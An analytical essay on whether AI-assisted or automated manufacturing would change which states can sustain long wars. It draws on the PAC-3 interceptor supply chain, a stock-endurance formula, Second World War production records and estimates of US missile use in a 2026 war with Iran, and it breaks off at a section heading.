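# Whether AI-Automated Manufacturing Will Change Which States Can Sustain Long Wars

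## What it takes to keep fighting

Armies in a long war use up weapons, ammunition, vehicles and people, and a state can keep fighting only while it replaces them about as fast as it loses them. Military writers call this kind of fighting attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down faster than the other can replace its losses. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have brought attrition back into defence planning, after decades in which Western governments prepared mostly for short, limited conflicts. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have also raised the question of whether factories and supply systems that AI helps to run, or may one day run alone, will change which states can sustain a long war.

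War uses up shells and missiles, destroys tanks, aircraft and drones, and wears out the equipment that survives. McGrath, Matlik and Pinon Fischer (2026), in *Connecting the Kill Chain to the Supply Chain*, expect replacing munitions and worn equipment to place the heaviest demands on industry in a major war, with aircraft using spare parts far faster than peacetime plans assume. Soldiers need replacing too, but Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, concludes from American wars since 1783 that a state can draft recruits much faster than it can arm them. During the build-up to the Second World War, some American troops trained with sticks instead of guns.

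Governments often expect to avoid the problem of sustaining a long war by winning quickly. Libicki's *Industrial Strength Defense*, a 1990 study for the US National Defense University, noted that Iraq invaded Iran with only a few weeks of war reserves; that war lasted eight years. Barrett's *You Go to War With the Industrial Base You Have* (2023) argues that wars between great powers nearly always drag on because both sides have the means and the motive to continue. Most of that record predates nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about how long two nuclear powers would fight, but it is better evidence that planners misjudge how long wars will last.

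### One missile, from ore to launcher

The PAC-3 MSE is an American interceptor, a missile that destroys incoming missiles, aircraft or drones. It is launched by the Patriot air-defence system. Lockheed Martin assembles it in Camden, Arkansas, but most of the work happens elsewhere. The company's *PAC-3 MSE Fast Facts* (2026) lists 400 suppliers in 37 US states and five countries. Many are sub-tier suppliers, which make parts or materials for the companies that assemble weapons. *Industrial Roadblocks* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that complex defence supply chains have ten or more levels, and that the company at the top may not know who is at the bottom.

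The first requirement is materials. Tim Cahill, who heads Lockheed's missile division, says titanium supply has held back production over the years because missile makers compete for the metal with commercial buyers, including golf-club makers. His remarks appear in TWZ's *Lockheed Martin’s Master Plan For Accelerating Munitions Production*, which is essentially the company's own account.

The rocket motor's propellant is usually a mixture of ammonium perchlorate, which is a salt rich in oxygen, aluminium powder as fuel, and a liquid polymer to bind them, according to Andøya Space's *Solid Propellants*. Workers grind the salt to powder, mix it with the other ingredients, pour the mixture into the motor case around a central core, and let it harden to about the consistency of a pencil eraser, as L3Harris' *Proven Propulsion* (2024) describes it. L3Harris makes the PAC-3 MSE's motor, also in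 Camden, and needs special buildings for the work. Expansion Solutions' *Expansion Supports Increased Production for U.S. Army Air Defense Programs* describes a new one of 75,000 square feet for casting, curing and final assembly, and another of 70,000 for preparing the cases. Testing also takes time, and Voyager Technologies, another motor maker, runs 84 quality tests on the raw materials for one of its propellants before production can start.

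The PAC-3 missile's seeker, the radar in the nose that guides it in its last seconds, comes from a single Boeing plant in Huntsville, Alabama. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) puts the plant's 2025 deliveries at 650 to 700. This supply limits how many missiles any company can assemble. In 2024 Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was making about 30 PAC-3 missiles a year, and The Kyiv Independent's *US-Japan Patriot missile production delayed by component shortage, Reuters reports* relayed officials' view that Japan could not increase production without more seekers. To make more of them, Boeing (2026) is adding a 35,000-square-foot building, hiring skilled staff and working with its suppliers to increase their output.

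A missile production chain can deliver only as much as its slowest stage. In a hypothetical example, a country that can make 700 seekers and 900 motors a year, and assemble 2,000 missiles, can finish only 700. Robots that double the speed of assembly would not raise that total. Raising seeker output to 1,000 would raise it only to 900, because motors would then be the limit. Many claims about automation and war confuse a gain at one stage with a gain in finished weapons.

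At Camden, workers and robots join the missile sections. After testing, qualification, packaging and handover to the government, the missiles travel by road, air or sea to launchers that may be an ocean away, along routes an enemy will try to cut. Every stage needs workers, and in *Industrial Mobilization*, Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020) expect security clearances alone to slow wartime hiring. Delivery has typically taken as long as three years from the contract. Adding capacity is also slow. The US Department of Defense's *PAC-3 MSE MSAR* (2023), a report on the programme's progress, records a December 2022 contract to raise output by a tenth, from 500 missiles a year to 550. The higher rate was to begin nearly two years later, in the last quarter of 2024.

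### How long a stock lasts

Endurance is how long a force can keep fighting at a given rate of use before a needed item runs out. For any one item it depends on the stock, S; the expenditure rate, e, which is the number used or lost per day; and the replacement rate, p, the number delivered to the forces per day. The stock shrinks each day by the difference between e and p, so the time until it is gone is

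T = S / (e − p)

A hypothetical force that starts with 1,000 interceptors, fires 20 a day and receives 2 a day would run out after about 56 days, because its stock shrinks by 18 a day. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Case | S | e | p | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 56 days |
| Twice the stock | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 111 days |
| Half the firing | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 125 days |
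| Twice the production | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 63 days |
| Production near expenditure | 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 500 days |
| Production equal to expenditure | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | No limit |

Doubling production from 2 missiles a day to 4 makes the stock last one week longer. Raising it from 18 to 20 makes the stock last indefinitely, because once p is at least as large as e the stock never runs out and the formula no longer applies. Extra output therefore helps a state much more when it already produces nearly as many missiles as it fires than when it produces only a small fraction of them.

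The formula assumes steady rates, but actual rates vary. McGrath and colleagues stress that wartime demand has peaks, so a force can run out of weapons during a peak even if its average rate of use looks sustainable. Production also takes time to rise because of lead time, the time from an order to the delivery of the finished weapon. Suppose the invented state orders more interceptors on the first day of the war and they start to arrive after two years. To keep firing 20 a day until then, it would need 18 × 730, or 13,140, missiles in stock, because current production replaces only 2 a day. With 1,000 in stock, it would have to cut its firing to between 3 and 4 a day. This arithmetic supports the argument in Loidolt's *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (2026) that what a state does before a crisis determines how far it can raise munitions output.

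A force also needs many items at once, and the one that runs out first limits how long it can fight, unless something else can do the same job. Running out of an item does not necessarily mean losing the war. Commanders ration a stock they expect to run out, which for interceptors means letting more enemy missiles through.

### Surge and mobilization

A government can raise the replacement rate through surge, a temporary rise in output from the existing defence industry, or through mobilization, which turns a large part of the civilian economy and workforce to war production. Libicki put surge at 50 to 200 percent above peacetime rates and expected mobilization to come later and reach much higher levels. He warned that analysts who failed to distinguish the two had persuaded themselves to accept a period of feeble increases at the start of a big war.

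Factories that surge production soon run into limits. A plant that works one eight-hour shift, five days a week, cannot triple its output by running day and night if one of its machines, often a piece of test equipment, already runs around the clock. Libicki estimated that getting another would take a year or more. Cancian and colleagues calculated that American industry would need an average of 13.8 years to replace the country's whole inventory of major weapons at the efficient peacetime rate, and 8.4 years at the surge rate. These figures are imprecise, because the budget forms they used were full of errors and they had to discard some of them. But those errors are too small to explain the gap between the years needed to replace the weapons and the months in which a war can empty a stockpile.

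Manufacturers can raise output faster in a crisis if they already have parts in stock. Libicki cites the Sparrow, an air-to-air missile whose makers tripled output within five months during the Berlin Wall crisis because they held unusually large stocks of components. In a 1983 study by industry and government, each dollar that firms spent on such preparation before a crisis allowed about eight dollars' worth of extra production during it. Peacetime buyers rarely pay for idle parts and machines, so this extra capacity tends to be missing when war comes.

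Mobilization can go much further, as it did in the United States during the Second World War. American factories built about three million cars in 1941 and, according to McGrath and colleagues, only 139 more during the rest of the war, while the car makers turned out guns, trucks, tanks and aircraft engines. Harrison estimates that a state can devote at most 35 to 45 percent of its national income to defence; the United States reached 43 percent in that war, and Ukraine 37 percent in 2023. Converting a car plant would be harder today because some military work, such as applying stealth coatings, needs tools and processes that civilian firms do not have. It would be easier to switch to trucks and other equipment with civilian equivalents, or to the cheapest guided weapons. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* compares the Barracuda-500M, a low-cost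 cruise missile, with the Tomahawk. The first 1,000 Barracudas are expected in 2027 under a May 2026 agreement, while the Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. Defence writers use the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap guided weapons and drones that a force can use up freely.

The current plan for the PAC-3 MSE fits neither category well. Lockheed aims to raise production from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, which requires about four years, billions of dollars and new factories. The plan expands the arms industry in advance, and it depends on Congress continuing to fund it.

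### What "automated" can mean

The word "automation" covers things that would affect a war economy very differently, so three terms need defining here. Programmed automation, which is common, means machines that repeat motions engineers have set in advance, as most industrial robots have done. Lockheed Martin's *Mission Focused* describes assembly robots on the PAC-3 missile line, and the company's *Meeting the Demand for Missile Defense through Transformation* describes an automated line that assembles and checks the missile's radio electronics.

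AI-assisted production means factories with human staff where AI helps with design, planning, inspection or machine control. This also exists, though companies often mix present practice with intention when describing it. Cahill, for example, talks of "looking at how" Lockheed can apply AI to make its production more adaptive, which is still a plan.

In a fully automated industry, machines would do all the work, including making more machines. No such industry exists, and economists writing about it are forecasting. The Camden plan shows how far off it is. CSIS reports that the contract to triple PAC-3 MSE output will support 50 percent more jobs at the plant. The plant also builds other missiles, so the two figures do not give an exact productivity gain, but they suggest that it expects to get much more from each worker and still needs to hire.

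### More output, or a different order

Evidence that automation raises output is often mistaken for evidence that it changes the ranking of states. If every state's factories became twice as productive, the largest producer would still be the largest. Harrison calls mobilization "inherently relative", meaning that what counts is how fast a state can replace its losses relative to how fast its enemy can.

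Equal gains in production can still change which state lasts longer. Suppose states A and B each fire 20 missiles a day. A has a stock of 2,000 and makes 2 a day, so it lasts 111 days. B has a stock of 800 and makes 8 a day, so it lasts 67. If automation doubles production in both, A lasts 125 days and B lasts 200. B outproduced A all along, but now it also outlasts A, because the same proportional gain helps a state more if it relies on its factories rather than its stockpile. But firing may rise along with output, since more missiles on one side usually mean more for the other to shoot down. If firing doubles too, both states run out in half the original time, and A again lasts longer.

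Automation might make labour less scarce, which would help some states more than others and so could change which of them can sustain a long war. Factories and armies compete for the same people in a long war, so a state with a small or ageing population stands to gain if its factories need fewer workers. How much it gains depends on whether the front still needs soldiers. Harrison thinks it will, because in American experience uncrewed aircraft have taken as many people to operate and maintain as crewed ones.

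As labour matters less, control of machines, materials, energy or AI may come to matter more. A 2025 statement by the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, quoted by CSIS, suggests that China supplied 70 percent of the machine tools and 90 percent of the older types of chip that Russia needed to rebuild its arms industry. Guided weapons depend on refined rare earths, and Barrett put China's share of refining at 80 to 90 percent in 2023. Harrison adds that electricity and data centres could also limit a war effort. States that already hold these inputs would probably pull further ahead, which would reinforce the present ranking. A small, rich state could need fewer factory workers but depend more on another country's robots, magnets and chips.

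## Production records from the Second World War

No great power has since turned as much of its economy over to war as several did between 1939 and 1945. The national accounts, factory reports and shipyard files of those years, which economists and historians have studied, are the fullest record of how far and how fast states can raise the replacement rate. The factories had no computers, so the record provides no direct evidence about AI, but it can be used to test two assumptions behind the question: that output decides long wars, and that a shortage of workers is what limits output.

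### National income and weapons

In *The economics of World War II*, Mark Harrison (1998) divides the war into two periods. Until late 1941 or 1942, Germany and Japan beat a richer coalition through surprise, speed and skill. After that the armies wore each other down, and the Allies' larger economies let them replace their losses and survive their mistakes. Harrison's figures put the gross domestic product (GDP) of the Allied great powers at 2.0 times that of the Axis powers in 1941 and 3.1 times in 1944, when American GDP was nearly double its 1938 level.

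The table puts Harrison's figures beside estimates of munitions output that Raymond Goldsmith, formerly of the US War Production Board, published in 1946. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints Goldsmith's estimates. GDP is in 1990 dollars and munitions are in 1944 American prices.

| State | GDP per head, 1938 ($) | GDP, 1943 ($bn) | Share of income spent on war, 1943 | Munitions, 1943 ($bn) | Combat aircraft, 1942–44 | Tanks and self-propelled guns, 1942–44 |
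|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,134 | 1,399 | 43% | 38 | 153,100 | 86,000 |
| Britain | 5,983 | 361 | 55% | 11 | 61,600 | 20,700 |
| Soviet Union | 2,150 | 305 | 61% | 14 | 84,800 | 77,500 |
| Germany | 5,126 | 426 | 70% | 13.5 | 65,000 | 35,200 |
| Japan | 2,356 | 194 | 43% | 4.5 | 40,700 | 2,400 |
| Italy | 3,244 | 137 | 21% | n/a | 8,900 | 2,000 |

Over those three years the Allies made 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and 4.7 times as many tanks. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* puts the ceiling on war spending for any state at 35 to 45 percent of income. Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany all spent well above that share on the war. Japan was still within the ceiling in 1943 but reached 76 percent in 1944.

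Foreign supplies explain part of the gap. Under Lend-Lease, which began in March 1941, the United States sent its allies weapons and other goods, and both it and the recipients counted them as their own war effort. Harrison's 1988 article therefore calculates two shares for each country, one for everything its forces used and one for what its own economy paid for. In 1943 Britain used 57 percent of its net national income on the war and paid for 47 percent itself. The Soviet figures were 76 and 58 percent. Germany's were 76 and 60 percent, and it took the difference from the countries it had conquered. Even the smaller figures are above 45 percent, so the ceiling fits the United States better than states fighting for survival. Harrison's later estimates for the Soviet Union are lower, as the table shows, but still far above the ceiling. Neither Germany nor Japan held its highest share for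 long before its economy collapsed.

A country can spend a high share of its income on war without producing many weapons. Germany's military spending rose from 40 percent of national income in 1940 to 52 percent in 1941, while Goldsmith put its munitions output at $6 billion in both years. Much of the extra spending went on soldiers. In 1941 Germany spent 0.8 marks on munitions for every mark of military pay, while Britain spent 3.4 pounds for every pound of pay, partly because it put more into ships and aircraft. German industry also depended on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept altering the product. Harrison dates its shift to mass production to 1942 and 1943.

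Scherner and Streb (2017) trace the German armaments "miracle" of 1944 to before the war, and doubt popular accounts that credit the rise in output to Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942. They read the audit reports of six arms firms and found that the government introduced fixed-price contracts in 1937 and ordered aircraft makers to concentrate on a few types in 1938. Production then grew steadily as firms gained experience and added plant.

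### Why richer states mobilized more

Harrison (2004) concludes in *Why the Rich Won*, a paper on both world wars, that the best way to prepare for war was to be large and prosperous beforehand. He measures economic development by GDP per head. Across 20 national records, prewar development, with an allowance for which war it was, accounts for about three fifths of the variation in how far output rose or fell. Development also accounts for most of the variation in how quickly governments shifted income to the war and in how many soldiers they recruited, once he allows for distance from the fighting and the Soviet economic system.

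Farming explains much of the link. In a poor country most people worked the land and grew little more than they ate, so taking young men and horses for the army left too few people to feed everyone else. The few factories switched from cloth and tools to arms, so peasants had nothing to buy with their earnings and stopped selling food, and the towns went hungry. British and American farmers, by contrast, grew more when the government paid them more, and a small farm workforce could feed a large army and many arms workers.

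The statistical link between income per head and war output is weaker than Harrison's headline result suggests. When he adds distance from the fighting to the calculation, income no longer helps explain output, because the richest countries were also the ones across an ocean. He then drops distance, but 20 records are too few to separate its effect from that of wealth. His results for spending and recruitment are stronger, because income still helps explain both after he allows for distance. He also warns against extending the pattern far beyond 1914 to 1945, since nuclear weapons now let a small rich state or a large poor one acquire devastating force cheaply.

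If Harrison is right about the mechanism, automation outside the arms industry could matter as much as automation inside it. Robots in a missile plant would free only the people who work there, while AI that raised output per worker on farms, in transport and in offices would free people for the army and the factories, as tractors and good railways did for the rich states of the 1940s.

### How the Soviet Union out-produced Germany

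Soviet income per head before the war was about 40 percent of the German level. The German invasion cut Soviet GDP by about a third between 1940 and 1942, and precedent suggested a Soviet collapse. Yet in 1942 Soviet factories made 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,200, and 21,700 combat aircraft to Germany's 11,600.

Tank counts exaggerate the Soviet lead over Germany. In Goldsmith's prices, the Soviet Union made about $41.5 billion of munitions from 1942 to 1944 and Germany $39 billion, a difference of 6 percent. The Soviet Union concentrated on the land war and built only 55 major warships in those years, while Germany built 703 submarines. Germany also had to divide its weapons among several fronts, and Harrison's 1998 chapter assumes that two thirds of them went east. Matching Germany in value was still remarkable for an economy 30 percent smaller in 1942 and 1943.

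Preparation partly explains why Soviet arms production survived the German invasion. The government had spent heavily on rearmament in the 1930s and placed arms orders throughout civilian industry, so many ordinary plants already had experience making military parts. After the invasion, the government and local managers moved arms factories east, out of the German army's path, with managers often acting before orders came from Moscow. Between 1940 and 1942 the state shifted 44 percent of national output from civilian to military use, a larger two-year shift than any other power managed. By late 1941 these measures had saved the arms plants but left steel, coal, electricity, transport and housing in chaos, and it took until the end of 1942 to restore a working balance.

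The Soviet war effort depended on the state's control of food. Stalin's collective farms were a disaster for peacetime development, but they stopped peasants from withholding grain as they had in the First World War. The army and war workers ate first, and the peasants lived on what was left. The Soviet Union was the only warring great power to suffer mass starvation, and it lost 18 to 19 percent of its working population.

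Lend-Lease mattered more to the Soviet Union after 1942 than during the crisis of that year. Harrison (1988) estimated that net imports were worth about 9 percent of Soviet net national income in 1942 and about 18 percent in 1943. The Soviet Union therefore relied mostly on its own resources for the 1942 surge, and foreign supplies then helped it sustain the effort. The case shows that a poorer state can match a richer one for several years if it prepares early, concentrates on a few kinds of weapon and can force its people to go without.

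### Weapons lost before they reached the front

The historian Phillips O'Brien argues in a chapter for Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020) that Allied air and sea power destroyed most of the Axis weapons that mattered before they could reach a battlefield. He challenges the view that the armies wore each other down in combat.

O'Brien starts with how the major powers divided their spending on weapons. In July 1944, when German munitions output peaked, aircraft made up 48 percent of it and armoured vehicles under 8 percent. Britain, the United States and Japan each put at least 70 percent into air and sea weapons, and only the Soviet Union gave priority to the land war. The Allies attacked Axis output at three stages. They sank ships and cut railways, so that bauxite, steel and fuel never arrived and many weapons were never made. They bombed the factories.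 They also forced the Axis to rush finished aircraft to distant fronts with half-trained pilots, poor maintenance and undiscovered faults. By O'Brien's count, the Axis eventually lost as many aircraft on the way to the front as in combat, and Japan at times lost up to twice as many on the way.

Some of his comparisons are less secure. He puts German armour losses at the battle of Kursk in 1943 at about 0.2 percent of annual output. This must mean output of all munitions, because 0.2 percent of the 10,700 tanks and self-propelled guns Germany made that year would be about 20 vehicles. Tank losses look small by that measure partly because tanks were a small share of German munitions output. He also calls Japan at least the economic equal of the Soviet Union from 1942 to mid-1944, since the two produced similar amounts of steel and Japan produced twice as much aluminium. But on Harrison's figures,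 Japanese GDP was 72 percent of Soviet GDP in 1942 and 64 percent in 1943.

Even if O'Brien is right about the losses, the argument from output largely holds. The Allies made 2.6 combat aircraft for every Axis one. If, for illustration, the Axis had lost a third of its aircraft before combat and the Allies a tenth, the ratio at the front would have been 3.5 to 1. Losses before combat widened the Allied lead, and the aircraft and ships that inflicted the Axis losses came from the same factories that had created it. O'Brien does weaken the case for counting weapons as they leave the factory, because endurance depends on deliveries to the forces. A state that cannot protect its sea lanes, railways and airfields gets less from every extra aircraft it builds.

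Anglo-American bombing held German aircraft production about 10 percent below plan in the second half of 1943, but combat aircraft output rose from 11,600 in 1942 to 34,100 in 1944. Raids on single industries such as ball bearings achieved less than planners had hoped, because bombers could not destroy whole plants until 1944 and because manufacturers found substitutes. The economist Mançur Olson, whose work Harrison describes in the same collection, concluded that no particular good is essential to a modern economy, even though some uses are, because most uses can be met in several ways. Germany also invested in new plant faster than bombing destroyed it, and all six great powers ended the war with more machine tools than they had at the start.

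Attacks on movement did more harm, and by the second half of 1944 they had pushed German and Japanese output far below what their factories could have made. The Japanese aircraft maker Mitsubishi had raised production by organising many small parts suppliers, and its output collapsed late in the war when bombing and an earthquake destroyed that network. A highly automated assembly plant that buys its parts from hundreds of firms would be vulnerable in the same way.

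### Learning curves and Liberty ships

Factory records show how output per worker changed as production grew. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a regular pattern: each time a factory doubles the total number of aircraft it has made, the labour needed for the next one falls by a constant percentage. In its usual form the learning curve is

h(n) = h(1) × n^(−b)

where h(1) is the labour hours for the first aircraft, h(n) the hours for the nth, and b a number that sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours and each doubling cuts the hours by 20 percent, which makes b about 0.32. The second aircraft then takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about 10,700. The next cut of 20 percent would need another 1,024 aircraft. Gains come fast at first and then slow down, and a plant that switches to a new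 model goes back towards the top of the curve.

The Liberty ship, a standard welded cargo ship, became the textbook case of learning by doing. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, counts 2,699 of them from 16 American yards over four years, the largest run of any class of ship. The yards built large sections elsewhere and joined them on the slipways, and output per worker rose quickly. Economists long attributed the rise entirely to the same people getting better through practice with the same equipment.

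Thompson examined the yards' records and found that their equipment had changed. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose along with capital per worker, according to the first version of his study in 1997. Quality, which he measured by a ship's chance of developing fractures that endangered its crew, fell. The published article, Thompson (2001), reports that estimates of the learning rate change once he includes spending on plant. Learning still happened, but some of the gains that had been credited to experience came from cranes, buildings and lower standards.

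### Whether war made factories more productive

Learning curves have another flaw. The military gave more orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so productive plants gained more experience, which then seemed to explain their productivity. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) finds in the records of American aircraft plants that the lines that had made the most aircraft were already ahead of the others the year before.

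Ilzetzki looks for changes in orders that had nothing to do with how good a plant was. His monthly data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. For each production line, he uses the output of all the other lines that made the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters, trainers or transports. Strategy drove the demand for each type. The services wanted trainers early, bombers after Pearl Harbor, and transports for the invasions of 1943. When the other bomber lines were busier, a given bomber line probably had more orders too, whatever its own record.

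A one percent increase in demand raised a production line's output per labour hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, rose by a similar amount. If the labour effect held for large changes in demand, doubling a line's orders would raise its output per hour by about a quarter.

The gains were larger in plants already under strain. Ilzetzki measures strain by how close a plant came to running its busiest shift around the clock. In plants that started above the median on this measure, extra demand raised output per hour by 60 percent more than in the others, and raised total factor productivity by twice as much. Managers who could not add hours had to change how they worked. They moved from near-handmade aircraft to production lines with interchangeable parts, passed about a tenth of their hours to outside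 plants, and tried to keep workers from missing shifts or quitting. This evidence suggests that a plant's capacity depends partly on how people organise the work.

Field (2025) calculates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that total factor productivity in US manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, or about 9 percent in all, after rising by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that it fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. He blames sudden changes in what factories made, as well as shortages, hoarding and stoppages.

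Heavy bombers show why wartime productivity is hard to measure. Unit costs fell as a plant built more B-24s, and the same happened after it switched to the larger B-29. Each production run on its own shows rising productivity. But the B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, and nobody can say how much of the difference paid for a better aircraft and how much was inflation. Government statisticians during the war assumed that munitions prices had stayed flat.

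The two findings conflict less than they seem. Ilzetzki compares production lines with one another, so his method removes anything that affected every plant in the same month, such as a shortage of materials. He also treats each model separately, which leaves out the losses from changing from one to the next, and he measures aircraft before they went to centres that adapted them for the army or navy. Field's totals include these effects and also cover civilian factories. But they depend on difficult choices about prices, and some economists, including Robert Gordon, still do not accept them. They also count government-built plant suited to weapons nobody was ordering in 1948, which may make the fall look worse than it was for a factory in use.

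Productivity gains account for a small part of the wartime increase in American munitions output, which rose more than ninefold, from $4.5 billion in 1941 to $42 billion in 1944. Ilzetzki's industry totals imply that total factor productivity in aircraft manufacturing rose about 35 percent between 1942 and 1945, with output measured by the number of aircraft. The rest of the increase in munitions output came from more workers, longer hours, new buildings and machines, and materials diverted from civilian industry.

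### Machine tools, car plants and time

The American build-up took years even though money and factory space were plentiful. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft, which leading economists thought was beyond the country's capacity. British and French orders were already paying for new plants. Field finds that by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American industry had completed only one in twelve of the more than 300,000 aircraft it would build by the end of the war, and barely 5 percent of the war's military spending had occurred. Economic mobilization peaked in November 1943, three and a half years after Roosevelt set his goal and almost two years after Pearl Harbor.

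Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, ran short first. They were almost the only thing the US government rationed before Pearl Harbor. In Ilzetzki's data, spending on a new aircraft plant took about nine months, on average, to produce working floor space.

Planners then ordered more than industry could make. By mid-1942 the value of war contracts exceeded the national product of 1941. Army officers warned that year of tanks without guns, guns without sights and new plants idle for lack of materials. German ministers had made the same complaint in 1917. Harrison argues in *Why the Rich Won* that the United States was rich enough to absorb the waste, while the German economy of 1917 was not. American agencies still took about eighteen months to set up a coherent system for allocating scarce inputs.

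Car plants contributed equipment, people and a production method. Before 1940, aircraft makers built to order, nearly by hand, and insisted that line production could not work for a machine with hundreds of thousands of parts. A Ford executive who visited one factory compared it to a tailor cutting a suit. Advice and managers from the car industry helped to change this, but aircraft makers adopted the new methods only when orders became large enough to repay the cost. British planners had also seen the car industry as a valuable reserve. In 1940 one economist took comfort from the fact that Britain made more cars than Germany and France together, according to David Edgerton's chapter in Broadberry and Harrison's collection.

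Converting a plant reduces output at first. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, notes that Ford's production fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927, when the company retooled for a new model. Output fell because the machines were specialised, fast at one job and useless for another. During the war, the American services kept production runs long by agreeing to buy standard aircraft and alter them afterwards at separate centres. Today's reconfigurable factories are designed to reduce the output lost in conversion.

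### Labour among the other limits

Workers became scarce at different times in different countries. In the United States, unemployment was 10.9 percent when Germany invaded France in May 1940, so many people were looking for jobs when the first wave of orders arrived. By 1944 the head of the War Production Board called manpower the most critical factor in war production, though he also wrote that the shortages were local and never general. Labour was short much earlier in the Soviet Union and Germany because their armies had taken so many men. In the Soviet Union, many others also had to keep working on farms.

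Labour-saving machines would therefore have helped those two states most, and the United States mainly in the last two years. They would not have brought peak American output forward by much, because shortages of machine tools, buildings and materials, along with muddled priorities, limited output until 1943. In Japan, more automation would have made little difference to aircraft output by 1944, because ships could no longer bring in enough bauxite to make aluminium.

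A factory run by AI would still need tools, materials and a building. AI might shorten some delays like those of 1940 to 1943, for example by designing tooling faster or matching orders to available parts. The records show which delays it would have to shorten, but not how much time it would have saved.

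## Munitions use and production in Ukraine and Iran

The aircraft plants of the 1940s took about three years to reach full output. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the United States used about half of its best Patriot interceptors in 39 days. The war in Ukraine has lasted much longer, since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and arms makers have had time to respond. Some multiplied their output and others barely raised it. The reasons affect how much automation could help, because robots help only where factory-floor work limits output.

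### Missiles used against Iran

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets before a ceasefire in April ended the first phase of the war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Fighting resumed in the summer after another truce failed.

The size of American missile stocks is secret, so CSIS analysts Mark Cancian and Chris Park estimated it from public budget documents in *Last Rounds?*, published in April. They added up about twenty years of deliveries, took off 5 percent for training and testing, and subtracted transfers to Ukraine and known use in earlier campaigns. They based their estimates of use against Iran on Pentagon statements, figures from Gulf governments and past patterns of firing. For Tomahawks, they relied on numbers that officials had reportedly given to journalists.

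The table covers Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), which both shoot down ballistic missiles, and the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that ships and submarines fire at land targets up to about 1,000 miles away. THAAD intercepts missiles at greater heights and distances than Patriot. The prewar Patriot figure is Cancian and Park's, reprinted in Small Wars Journal, an online military journal. Korte (2026), in *Stars and Stripes*, reported their July estimates of what remained. The November shares come from an automated news summary of their latest update, J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). The recovery dates are projections from May, in CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, so they don't account for missiles fired since.

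| Weapon | Stock before the war | Estimated use | Left in late July | Share used by November | Back to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 in 39 days | 759–827 | Two thirds | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | 452 | 174–218 by late July | 234–278 | Half | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Roughly 3,000 | Over 1,000 in 39 days | n/a | One third | Late 2030 |

About 1,000 missiles made up about a third of the Tomahawk stock, which implies a total of about 3,000. In the spring, Cancian and Park thought that American forces might have fired as many as 290 THAAD interceptors, according to Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*, but their July estimates imply no more than 218. New deliveries during the war may account for part of the gap. The estimates are good enough to distinguish a stock that has halved from one that is nearly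 full, but not to make much finer distinctions.

### How long the Patriots would have lasted

The endurance formula, T = S / (e − p), gives the time the Patriot stock would have lasted at the pace of those 39 days. The middle of the estimated range, 1,245 missiles, comes to about 31.9 a day. Lockheed Martin was making about 600 a year, or 1.6 a day, so

T = 2,330 / (31.9 − 1.6) ≈ 77 days

At the planned 2,000 missiles a year, or 5.5 a day, the stock would have lasted about 88 days. More than tripling production therefore adds eleven days. Uncertainty about how many missiles American forces fired makes a larger difference. At present output, the stock would have lasted 91 days under the low estimate and 67 under the high one. The results for both production rates also overstate how much production helps, because about half of the output goes to other countries. If only half reaches American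 forces, the stock would have lasted 75 days at today's output and 80 at the planned rate. To replace Patriots as fast as American forces fired them, Lockheed would have had to make more than 11,000 a year.

The stock figure is also generous because it includes about 1,000 interceptors of an older PAC-3 type, as well as missiles in Europe and Asia that commanders wanted to keep there.

The United States did not run out of Patriots after 77 days, mainly because Iran fired less. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. After a week, by CSIS's count, drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile launches by 90 percent. In late July, CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reported that Iran had launched at a lower rate since the fighting resumed than before the ceasefire. About 800 Patriots were still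 left five months after the war began. The 77-day figure therefore applies to a war against an enemy that can keep up a heavy pace of attack, as Cancian and Park expect China to do.

The shortage affected American decisions long before stocks ran out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), James Lindsay describes the Pentagon moving weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and cites press reports that a lack of interceptors led President Trump to call off a major attack in July. PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026) reports that an American defence official and a NATO official told the Associated Press that the interceptor shortage in Europe was "beyond critical".

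### The Pentagon's dispute of the shortage

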